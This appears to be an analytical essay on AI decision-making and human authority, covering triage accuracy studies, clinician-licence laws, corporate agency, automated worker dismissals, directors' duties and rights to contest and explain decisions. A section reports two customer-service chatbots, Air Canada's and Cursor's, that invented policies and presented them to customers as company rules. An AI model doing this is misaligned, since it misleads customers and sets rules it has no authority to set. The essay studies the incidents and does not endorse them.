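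A larger study compared how well nurses and a machine learning model predicted whether emergency patients would be admitted to hospital. *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* reports that the model, trained on 1.8 million earlier visits, correctly predicted the outcome of 85.4 per cent of 46,912 new visits in September and October 2024, while nurses correctly predicted 81.6 per cent. The model identified 70.8 per cent of the patients who were later admitted, and the nurses 64.8 per cent. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone. More than 500 nurses at seven hospitals took part, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* (2025), which suggests using the predictions to prepare beds earlier.

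That use seems sensible, but admission records, like those behind the pneumonia model, partly reflect what doctors did. If a hospital had always been too slow to admit elderly patients, its records would be a poor guide to who needed a bed.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. In four studies of adults who might deteriorate or need critical care, the models had a pooled AUC of 0.874, which means that a randomly chosen patient who had the bad outcome would get a higher risk score than one who didn't about 87 per cent of the time. The review found too little evidence on calibration and on performance in new hospitals, and concluded that the models were not ready for routine use.

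It also projected outcomes for 10,000 emergency visits. Under its assumptions, AI could lead staff to miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses but could also cause 45 to 120 more false alarms, which could delay care for other people in the queue. As with the bank's threshold for refusing loans, the number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports much larger benefits from a study of 18,000 patients in Istanbul. Complications occurred in 4.42 per cent of patients whom nurses triaged with an AI system, compared with 7.15 and 10.25 per cent under two standard methods, and fewer patients died in the department. These results deserve caution because the study took place at one hospital, is described as both randomised and observational, and has a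 reported ethics approval date months after the data collection. It also excluded patients who needed immediate life-saving treatment, the group that matters most when patients compete for an intensive-care bed.

### Laws that require a licensed clinician

Some laws give clinicians a decision that software might make more accurately. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may decide that the treatment is unnecessary. The law therefore requires both legal authority and competence, so a licensed dermatologist may still be the wrong person to refuse a heart operation.

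The US government's Medicare programme has a similar requirement in WISeR, a pilot designed to run in six states for six years from January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, before Medicare pays for them. Only a licensed clinician can decide that Medicare should not pay. The companies apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, so a public body still chooses the standard. But the companies receive a share of the money saved by avoiding unnecessary care, which gives them a reason to refuse requests.

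A licence shows that a clinician once met a minimum standard of skill, and a model may exceed that standard. A licence also legally permits her to practise and places her under professional duties. If she breaches them, a licensing board can discipline her or take away her livelihood. Even when her employer profits from refusals, she therefore has a duty to consider the patient and a personal reason to do so. She may still fail to judge independently and simply approve whatever the system recommends, a problem known as automation bias.

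If a system became perfectly accurate about medical necessity, the argument for requiring a licence would be that someone with professional duties should be responsible for each refusal. A legislature might achieve that in another way, for example by making an insurer's medical director answerable for the system.

Both laws concern whether an insurer or Medicare will pay for care. A and B may both clearly need the intensive-care bed and have someone willing to pay for it, and neither law determines which of them gets it.

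### The cost of a less accurate decision-maker

Keeping a human in charge can lead to more deaths. NEJM Journal Watch describes a randomised trial of a warning system for hospital wards, covering 74 units and about 60,000 admissions. In the units that used the system, 0.55 per cent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 per cent in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. A hospital that rejected the system so that staff would rely on their own judgment would have to justify that choice to the families of patients who died.

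A trial of 15,965 patients, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, also found fewer deaths when a system warned doctors if a patient's heart tracing suggested a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3 per cent in the control group.

In both trials, however, the system gave information to clinicians, who decided what to do. The ward system also depended on nurses' skill. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* explains that the ward system calculates risk from when and how often nurses check on a patient. Worried nurses tend to check more often, and the system makes their worry visible to the rest of the team. Replacing them would remove the information the system needs. These trials are strong evidence for using accurate outputs,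 but they do not show that patients would do better if the outputs settled decisions.

Other results favour giving models more control. Adding nurses' predictions did not improve the admission model. Brodeur and colleagues also report that, on five practice cases about treatment decisions, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 42 per cent, doctors using GPT-4 scored 41 per cent, and the preview version of o1 scored 86 per cent. If these results carried over to real patients, asking a doctor to make the final decision could waste much of a model's advantage.

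Suppose a hospital has properly adopted the largest-gain rule and faces 1,000 decisions a year like the one between A and B. Doctors identify the patient with the larger gain 85 per cent of the time, while a model does so 95 per cent of the time. With each mistake, the bed goes to someone whose chance of survival rises by 0.2 instead of someone whose chance would rise by 0.4, which adds 0.2 deaths on average. Leaving the decisions to doctors would therefore lead to 100 more mistakes and about 20 more deaths a year than using the model.

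The patients who died would have a serious complaint, because the hospital had already decided who should be treated first and then chose a worse way of finding that person. Telling them that a doctor had made the mistake herself would not answer that complaint.

Their complaint would be weaker if the hospital had not adopted a rule. The fact that the model saves more lives is a strong reason to use it for someone who already thinks the hospital should save the most lives. Someone who gives priority to younger patients could accept every figure and still object. Even if better results are enough to justify using the model, as an instrumentalist might say, the hospital would first have to decide which results were better.

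### Adopting the model by public rule

A health authority could try to meet both sides' concerns by adopting the rule and the model together. After public consultation, it might decide that a scarce bed goes to the patient with the largest estimated gain in survival, according to a named version of a tested model. Doctors would follow the ranking unless they knew a relevant fact missing from the model's data, such as a test result from the last hour. They would have to record that fact, and the authority would check whether these exceptions improved survival.

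This would answer the objection that nobody with the right to choose had authorised the model's rule. It would also save most of the patients whom less accurate doctors would have failed. A doctor who disliked the rule could argue for changing it but could not quietly apply her own to a patient.

Replacing the model with one that predicts the same outcome more accurately would be a technical improvement, but extending the liver score from five years to ten would change the rule, so the authority would have to approve it even if the supplier called it an update. The authority would also need to decide how to handle near-ties. If two patients' predicted gains are 0.31 and 0.30, the difference may be smaller than the model's margin of error, and tossing a coin would be fairer than treating the higher score as a stronger claim.

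Public adoption would not make every rule just. A majority could vote to put disabled patients last, and an accurate model would then apply that unjust rule efficiently. Courts and equality laws would still have to limit what the authority could choose. Some people also believe that a human must make any decision about who lives, and public consultation would not prove them wrong. But if the authority therefore required a doctor to make each choice afresh, it would have to accept the extra deaths.

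The authority might even reject the largest-gain rule and choose a lottery. With a hundred pairs like A and B, it could expect about 110 survivors instead of 120. The ten people who would have lived under the other rule suffer a real loss, but their complaint would be about the authority's choice of rule, since a more accurate model could not save them while the lottery was in force. Before the authority chose, however, the public could learn from an accurate model how many more people were likely to die under a lottery.

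## Institutional role and who may decide for a company

A health authority can adopt a ranking model by public rule because a legislature gave it that power. Companies have no legislature, and they mostly settle who may decide in their name by giving people positions. What a person can commit the company to depends on her position rather than on how well she does the job.

### The power of an office

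Suppose a chain of shops lets its branch managers order stock worth up to £5,000. If a manager orders £4,000 of umbrellas in a drought, the chain has to pay for them. A retired buyer who knows far more about umbrellas than he does couldn't have cancelled the order. The manager's power comes with the job, covers only certain matters, and ends when he leaves.

Actual authority is the legal term for the power a company has really given someone. Some of it is explicit, like the £5,000 limit, and some comes with the job. For example, a branch manager with a burst pipe can call a plumber without written permission.

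Apparent authority depends on what the company's conduct leads outsiders to believe. If the manager orders £8,000 of stock from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the chain may still have to pay, because it put him in a job that normally includes placing such orders. In *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a director hired architects as if he were the managing director. Nobody had appointed him to that post, but the board had let him act in it, so the English Court of Appeal made the company pay. The appearance of authority has to come from the company, so a stranger who merely claims to be its manager can't bind it.

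Delegation means letting someone else use a power that you hold. The manager may let his deputy order stock if the chain allows it, but he can't give her a higher limit than his own, and he is still accountable for what she orders. A company can also ratify an unauthorised act, which means approving it afterwards so that it counts as the company's own.

Software doesn't fit neatly into these rules, because a legal agent is normally a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI system can therefore commit a company to an order or a letter without holding any office, much as a rubber stamp with the director's signature can.

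### Reporting, applying and making a policy

An AI system that handles staff questions could produce all three sentences below, which look alike on a screen but are different acts.

| Act | Example | How it could be inaccurate | Standing it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a policy | "The company may dismiss anyone who is late three times in a month without an excuse." | The policy is different | None, except permission to speak for the company if it does so |
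| Applying a policy to a person | "You were late three times in June without an excuse." | The facts are different, or the rule means something else | None as an opinion, but a role in the company's procedure if the finding is to count against her |
| Making a policy | "From July, two late arrivals will be enough." | It can't be, because there is no earlier policy for it to match | The power to set rules for staff |

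A report of a policy needs to be little more than accurate, so a chatbot can tell an employee what the handbook says, as can a colleague who has read it. A new rule can be wise or fair, but it can't be accurate or inaccurate, and it takes effect only if the person who announces it has the power to set rules. If anyone else announces that two late arrivals are enough for discipline, the policy stays the same, however sensible the announcement is.

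When a policy is vague, it is hard to tell whether a system is applying it or making new policy. Suppose the employee was late because of a train strike, and the company has never decided whether a strike is an excuse. A system that outputs "no" has made a new rule while seeming to apply an existing one, as programmers do when they fill gaps in benefit rules. Ronald Dworkin thought that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer, which judges can find in the principles behind the rules. That is less plausible for a quickly written attendance policy. The accurate output would be that the policy doesn't cover strikes and that someone needs to decide.

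Luna, the AI agent in charge of the San Francisco shop, wrote an attendance policy, later found it again, and compared an employee's record with it. If the policy applied to the shop's staff, it was because Andon Labs had put Luna in charge there. Nobody at the café next door would have had to follow the same policy if Luna had sent it to them.

### Two chatbots that invented rules

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on two flights, applied within the 90 days, and got no refund.

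In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, the difference between the price of the flights and the reduced fare.

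The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and did not enforce the chatbot's rule. Negligent misrepresentation requires a careless statement that is untrue or misleading and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. If the chatbot had reported the policy correctly, Moffatt would have had no such claim. A passenger who had never seen the reply would have had no claim based on it either, because the chatbot had misreported the airline's policy without changing it.

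Moffatt still ended up with about as much money as if the rule had been real, because the statement came from the airline's own website. Air Canada would have owed him nothing if a travel blogger had made the same mistake, and even a blogger who described the policy perfectly would not have been speaking for the airline. The chatbot's statements counted as Air Canada's because they appeared on its website, whether or not they were true, although the error did affect what the airline owed.

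Cursor, an AI coding tool, had a similar problem in April 2025. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how users were logged out when they switched devices. A support email signed "Sam" told them to expect this under a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and the policy didn't exist. According to eWeek, cofounder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit, "We have no such policy." Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* adds that the company refunded the developer who raised the issue and began labeling AI replies to support emails.

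Truell could disown the rule in one sentence because he helped run the company. He could also have decided that one device per subscription was a good idea and announced it as a rule for new customers. The bot's statement would then have become true for those customers, but only because Truell had made the rule.

No court ruled on the Cursor incident, so it shows only what the company chose to do. Cursor could also disown the rule more easily than Air Canada could disown its promised refund. A company can usually drop a restriction it never meant to impose, and most customers will be pleased. But Moffatt had already bought the tickets by the time the airline corrected its chatbot.

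### What "may dismiss" leaves open

In the dismissal case the system has made no mistake. It reports the policy correctly and applies it correctly to the employee:

1. The company may dismiss an employee who breaks this rule.
2. She broke this rule.
3. Therefore the company may dismiss her.

The conclusion is true, but it only permits the company to act. Someone still has to decide whether to act, and "may" implies that the decision could go either way.

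The company's own arrangements determine who may decide for it. Suppose the handbook lets the branch manager dismiss staff but requires the personnel director's agreement for anyone with more than five years' service, and this employee has worked there for seven. The manager can't dismiss her without the director's agreement, and neither can a wiser manager from another branch. If the handbook doesn't cover dismissal, the power remains with the board or the senior managers it has put in charge of staff.

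The manager might consider that the employee was looking after her sick father, that a colleague got only a warning for the same breach in March, and that the branch will be short of staff until Christmas. The system could report all of this accurately and recommend a warning. That would help, but the records can't determine how much her seven years of good work should count. Managers could differ on whether to give her another chance, and the handbook allows either decision.

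A more powerful model could predict what this manager will decide. Suppose it correctly predicts on Thursday that she will choose dismissal on Friday, and the personnel department sends the letter immediately to save her the trouble. The department has then acted on a decision she has not yet made, just as an executor would if he paid the carer. She was still free to change her mind, even if she wasn't going to.

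The letter may still take effect. An employee who receives it on company paper and finds that her access card has stopped working can reasonably believe she has lost her job, and a court would probably let her hold the company to the dismissal. The manager could also ratify the dismissal on Monday. But apparent authority protects people who rely on what a company seems to have decided. It doesn't give the personnel department any right to make the manager's decision, and the manager could properly complain that the department had done so.

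The company could avoid the problem by replacing "may" with "will". An accurate report would then settle nearly everything, because whoever adopted the rule would already have exercised that discretion for every case. Staff would also benefit from knowing what to expect, and a manager could no longer forgive her friends and dismiss everyone else.

British law limits how far an employer can take this. In *Taylor v Parsons Peebles* (1981), a company had a policy of dismissing anyone who deliberately hit a colleague, and applied it to a man with twenty years of good conduct. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found the dismissal unfair because the test was what a reasonable employer would have done with this man, which the company could not settle in advance by policy. In most American states, employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so a rule that an employee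 "will" be dismissed would usually stand.

### Drivers dismissed by software

Some companies have already let software end people's work. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute between Uber and four drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told each driver that the decision was final, and three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there was no personal contact and that the drivers lost a significant part of their income.

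BDK Advokati reports that the court found Uber's decisions were based solely on automated decision-making, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. This finding also strengthened the drivers' claim to an explanation, because another article entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

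According to WageIndicator, drivers in a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, asked about the company's "fraud probability score". In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the day's three rulings against the two companies, Metikoš (2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information.

The drivers didn't need to prove their innocence to get this information. A driver who had cheated would have had the same right to know how the software reached its decision, so the rulings would matter even if Uber's system never made a mistake. But the rulings were only about information, and didn't give anyone a job back or establish who at Uber should have made the decision.

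Ola's score gives a probability of fraud, and a contract that allows termination for fraud does not obviously allow it for a high probability of fraud. If the score is well calibrated, about five in a hundred drivers with a score of 95 per cent have not committed fraud. Someone has to decide whether 95 per cent is enough to terminate a driver's contract, and that person sets a policy even if the software applies it from then on.

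### The supplier's role

The company that makes a decision often buys its software from another company. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns the supplier's responsibility. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them had rejected him. He sued Workday, rather than the employers, for discrimination.

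Workday replied that the employers had made the decisions. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let much of the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. If Mobley's allegations were true, as she had to assume at that stage, the employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She distinguished this from software that only applies an employer's own criteria. The maker of a spreadsheet does not become an employer's agent when the employer uses it to remove applicants without a driving licence.

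This is close to the difference between applying a policy and making one. An employer that asks for a licence has chosen the test, while one that asks for "the best candidates" has left much of the meaning of "best" to the supplier's system. In May 2025 Lin also allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40, but she did not decide then whether anyone had suffered discrimination.

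The ruling uses "agent" only to decide who can be liable under discrimination law. It doesn't mean that Workday could sign contracts for its customers, and holding the supplier liable doesn't excuse the employer. A more accurate system would not change who had rejected the applicants, but it could help defend against a claim, since American law sometimes allows a test that excludes more people from one group if it predicts how well applicants will do the job.

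### The terms of California's law

California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, regulates the employer directly. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), covers systems derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation, to assist or replace human discretion. It excludes databases and calculators. The act therefore probably covers a system that classifies an employee as a rule-breaker, but probably not a plain list of clock-in times.

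An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or terminate an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision, and can draw on the system's own data, managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading".

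An employer that primarily relied on the system must also give the employee a separate, plain-language notice when it tells her the decision. In the notice, the employer must state that a human reviewed the decision, that it may not retaliate against her for using her rights, and whom she can contact. She can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used.

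The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the act, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied with the act or did not rely primarily on the system. The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the act gives employees no separate right to sue, though they may try to enforce it through another California statute. A union can agree to waive the act in a collective agreement that says so clearly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. Certain federally required work on aircraft and defence is exempt. Unlike the Italian decree, the act doesn't make an unlawful dismissal void.

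The words "incomplete, or misleading" cover some outputs that are true. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads an employee's timecards and identifies chronic absenteeism. If her file shows that she was on legally protected leave, the employer can't use that output to discipline her, even if the system counted every absence correctly.

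The act is less clear about an output that is accurate, complete and not misleading. It requires a human to corroborate "the decision", but elsewhere it refers to corroborating the system's output. In the dismissal case, a reviewer could corroborate the output in five minutes by checking that the shift records show a breach, without considering whether to dismiss the employee or warn her. If that is enough, the act protects employees from false reports but does little to preserve the manager's discretion. The ban on sole reliance supports a stricter reading, because a company that confirms the breach and then dismisses automatically has left the choice of penalty to its system. The stricter reading seems better, but a court could reasonably adopt either.

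The act is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in October 2025 for its "overly broad restrictions", according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*. That bill would also have covered hiring and independent contractors, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The act as passed would therefore not help a job applicant like Mobley or a driver who works as a contractor.

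### What directors may adopt as policy

Someone must have the power to change "may" to "will" in a company's policy, and in most companies that power comes from the board of directors. Suppose an AI system studies ten years of records and recommends a rule of dismissal after three breaches. If the directors vote for the rule, it becomes company policy, just as the act ChatGPT drafted in Porto Alegre became law when the council adopted it. The rule would be valid even if the directors voted without thinking, though they might have failed in their duties to the company.

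*AI Judgment Rule(s)* (Langenbucher, 2024) examines those duties in American and German law. Boards may delegate many decisions to officers and employees and take advice on the rest, but they must "own" the decisions they make. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on information from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. German courts expect more. In a leading case, a board unlawfully raised capital on the advice of a lawyer who sat on the company's supervisory board. The directors said they had trusted him, but the court held that they should have checked whether his advice was plausible.

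Langenbucher argues that an AI system is neither an ordinary tool nor an expert in this sense. A director can ask why an expert expects a share offering to succeed and challenge the explanation. If nobody can inspect how a system works, its prediction may be based on hours of sunshine or the chief executive's looks without the directors ever knowing.

Much of her concern is about hidden errors, which an accurate system wouldn't make. But she also asks about a board that is uneasy about the new director an AI system suggests, but convinced that the system judges better than its members do. She leaves open whether the board owns the decision if it follows the suggestion. It seems that the board can own it. Directors who follow a source because its past choices turned out better than their own have made a judgment about what to trust, and they can defend that judgment to shareholders. They would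 still need to know what the system counts as a good director. An excellent record of selecting people who raise the share price within a year is not a reason to rely on the system if the company wants someone to question the chief executive.

Courts in many countries avoid second-guessing directors' honest and informed business decisions, a practice known in the United States as the business judgment rule. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, argue that boards deserve this deference only if AI tools "mediate, rather than substitute for, human judgment". They say courts defer to directors as the people who make the decisions, and directors who merely accept an output are no longer making them. Boards should therefore be able to show how they questioned a system, for example by recording directors' disagreements with it.

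One difficulty for this argument is that courts have other reasons to defer. Judges are not experts in business, and a failed decision always looks worse in hindsight. Both reasons apply equally to a board that followed a machine. Shareholders may also prefer directors who follow an accurate system to directors who interfere with it. Langenbucher cites studies in which people working with AI made worse decisions than the AI did alone.

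But even if a system is well calibrated, about three in ten of the takeovers it gives a 70 per cent chance of success will fail. When one does, shareholders can fairly ask why the board thought the risk worth taking. The board can't answer by saying that the system recommended the takeover, because the system's estimate was right and the board chose to accept a 30 per cent risk. Montagnani and Passador's argument is strongest on this point.

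They also discuss conflicts of interest, which accuracy doesn't remove. Suppose a director secretly owns part of the firm that supplies the board's takeover software. In the English case *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver*, directors had to give up profits they made through their position, even though they acted in good faith and the company also benefited. By the same reasoning, the director should have disclosed his interest even if every recommendation was excellent.

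The directors could go further and resolve that whatever the system recommends each quarter will automatically become staff policy. This would hand over the power to make rules instead of adopting a rule. Delaware law requires directors to be natural persons and puts the company's business under the board's direction. English law says directors must exercise independent judgment. A resolution covering all staff policy would be hard to reconcile with either body of law. A narrow one might be acceptable, since companies already let software change prices by the minute within limits that managers set.

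### Whether a company may delegate as it likes

A company's power to choose its managers is a good argument for letting it delegate more freely. It may put the founder's nephew in charge of staff, and he may dismiss people on a hunch. In most American states, an employee he dismisses has no legal claim unless his reason was unlawful. It would be odd if the company could give the decision to him but not to a system that always gets the facts right and treats similar cases alike. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that a lawful power to hire and fire is already legitimate, and on this argument a company that uses such a system is only exercising that power better.

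The argument works against the view that an employer must always use the best human judgment available, because the law has never required that. But it assumes that the company has delegated the decision. If the handbook gives dismissals to branch managers and a technician switches on automatic termination letters, the company hasn't chosen the system in the way it chose the nephew, because the technician had no power over dismissals to pass on. A company could easily overlook this, since changing a setting is much less formal than appointing a manager.

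The argument also fails where the law gives employees protections that the company can't waive on its own. Employers in Britain must act reasonably towards employees who qualify for protection from unfair dismissal, whether a person or a system makes the decision. California and Italy forbid dismissals that rest solely on automated systems. Under company law, directors who delegate must still supervise, so a board that never looked at how its system treated staff could breach its duty to the company even if every report was true.

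None of these limits requires a company to keep the discretion it now has. While the handbook says that the branch manager "may" dismiss someone for a breach, an employee dismissed on the system's report alone can object that the decision belonged to the manager. In a state that allows it, a board could remove that objection by openly changing "may" to "will", telling the staff, putting a named manager in charge of the system, and letting an accurate report of a breach end someone's employment. The employee might still object that nobody heard her side.

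## Contestability and the claim to be heard by a person

Suppose the employee in the dismissal case asks for a meeting. She accepts that the system is accurate and admits she broke the rule. Her manager might reasonably wonder what is left to discuss.

### Why anyone should be able to challenge a correct decision

The employee might want to look for errors, such as a shift record that belongs to a colleague with the same surname. If everyone knows the report is true, she no longer needs to look for errors, and the company could drop any checks that exist only to catch mistakes. But a report can be true without people knowing it. If only the company's software supplier can confirm the report, she has only the supplier's word, and she has as much reason to ask for proof as she would if the report were false.

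She might instead want to add a fact. Perhaps she was late because she stopped to help at a car crash. She still broke the rule, but the system may have had nowhere to record the crash. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that automated systems often accept only evidence that fits a field somebody created in advance, while a person can hear something unexpected and see that it matters. Language models weaken this contrast, because she could type her story and a model could read it. But she would still need the chance to tell it, and the person or system that received it would need the power to act on it.

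She might also dispute the rule itself, which may be unfair to parents if the first shift starts at the same time as the local school. Accuracy doesn't answer this objection. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan discuss a US healthcare system that chose patients for extra care by predicting their costs, and so underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. The designers may have picked a poor stand-in for medical need, as most people assume, but the textbook adds that their real aim may have been to save money. In that case, better predictions would only have served that aim more efficiently, and patients would have had to object to the aim itself. A dismissal meeting is a bad place for such an objection, because a branch manager can excuse one employee but can't change the rule.

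Finally, she might think the company owes her its reasons and a chance to reply, even if she expects to lose. The law sometimes protects this interest even when the decision was right. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), two Chicago students had been suspended from school without a proper hearing. The US Supreme Court held that they could recover up to one dollar even if the suspensions were justified. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a prisoner's claim to an oral hearing doesn't depend on how likely he is to win release. One of its reasons was that respect for people whose rights are at stake means they should be able to take part if they have something relevant to say.

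A sceptic could reply that a hearing that can't change anything is a performance, worth about one dollar. British employment law partly supports this view. Since *Polkey v AE Dayton Services* (1987), an employer who skips a fair procedure usually can't defend the dismissal by proving that the procedure would have made no difference, but a tribunal can reduce the compensation for that reason.

The sceptic's reply works only if the outcome really is fixed. In *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a school security guard had stated on his job application that he had no felony conviction, although he had one. The board dismissed him without hearing his explanation. The US Supreme Court held that he should have had a chance to respond first, because dismissal may be the wrong response even when the facts are clear. The employee is in the same position while her company's handbook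 says that it "may" dismiss her. (The American ruling protects only public employees with a right to keep their jobs, so it would not help her if she worked for a private company.)

### What a real challenge needs

To challenge a decision effectively, a person needs notice of it, the reasons for it, and an impartial reviewer with the power to change it. If any of these is missing, the others may be useless.

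Before the employee's access card stops working, the company should tell her that it is considering dismissing her. A month later the manager may have hired a replacement, and reversing the decision would mean dismissing someone else.

A person who wants to contest a decision needs reasons she can use. If she is told that she was late on 3, 9 and 17 June, she can explain what happened on those days, which she can't do if she is told only that her reliability is poor. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, warn that developers tend to write explanations for the people who use a system, such as landlords, and have little incentive to help the people it assesses. Even a true explanation can leave out the person's legal rights, which they argue she may also need to know to contest the decision.

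Rerunning an accurate system on the same records would give the same answer, so a rerun can't count as a second look. The reviewer has to consider something the system did not settle, such as the car crash, the choice between dismissal and a warning, or the fairness of the rule. The reviewer should also have no stake in defending the first decision.

A reviewer who agrees with the employee but can only write a memo saying so has no power to change the result. Abiri wants published deadlines, and remedies that can correct the rule as well as the individual outcome. Correcting the rule matters more as systems improve, because once a company has eliminated factual mistakes, a larger share of the remaining complaints will be about its rules.

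In the bed case there is no time for a hearing. Objections to the rule have to come before the emergency, and the full explanation has to come afterwards. By then the patient who didn't get the bed may be dead, in which case his family would hear it.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 was rated "well below" average. An expert for the teachers said there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99, but the two scores led to different ratings.

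The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. Nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. Education Week (2017) reported that neither the teachers nor the district could see how SAS calculated the scores.

In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The school district did not audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, although he had far more access to the code than any teacher. Even if someone found a mistake, the school district would not promptly correct it. It would have had to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which could have changed everyone else's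 score.

The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests. The laboratory's samples had been destroyed, so the men couldn't have them retested, and an appeals court overturned their dismissals. Houston's school district objected that the teachers had no right to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. The judge agreed that SAS could keep its secrets, but said the proper remedy was then to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

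The court had only allowed the claim to proceed to trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017. The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss Houston's teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards.

Even if every score had been correct, the teachers' argument would have been just as good, because they still couldn't have checked them. The case therefore supports a right to verify an output even if it turns out to be true.

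The ruling gives much less support to anyone who accepts the score but objects to its use. The court used "accuracy" narrowly, to mean that SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the method measured good teaching, because the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that may achieve little. If SAS had published its code and data, and every teacher had confirmed her own score, the argument that won the case would have failed. The teachers could still have said that test results are a poor measure of teaching, but the court would have offered them no remedy.

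### Rights to an explanation in Europe

European law puts more weight on understanding a decision than on recalculating it. In Austria, a mobile phone company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK. When she asked about the assessment, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good.

An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value it gave to each fact about her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. With these she could have checked whether Dun & Bradstreet had told her the truth.

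The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form that CK could easily understand. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access in such cases.

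According to the court, the main purpose of this right is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, so it is useful even when the score is correct. If CK learned that her address had lowered her score, she could object to lenders judging people by where they live, however well an address predicts unpaid bills. She might still need help from a court or regulator to confirm that the explanation was true. Mansi and colleagues also cite research in which judges did not find "what if" explanations intuitive.

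The ruling applies to decisions made solely by automated means, which can include a credit score that a lender relies on heavily, as the same court had held in *SCHUFA*. It would not clearly cover a decision by a manager who reads an accurate report and then judges for herself.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some of those decisions. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employee could therefore ask how much the report had influenced her manager, unless other EU law already gave her that right.

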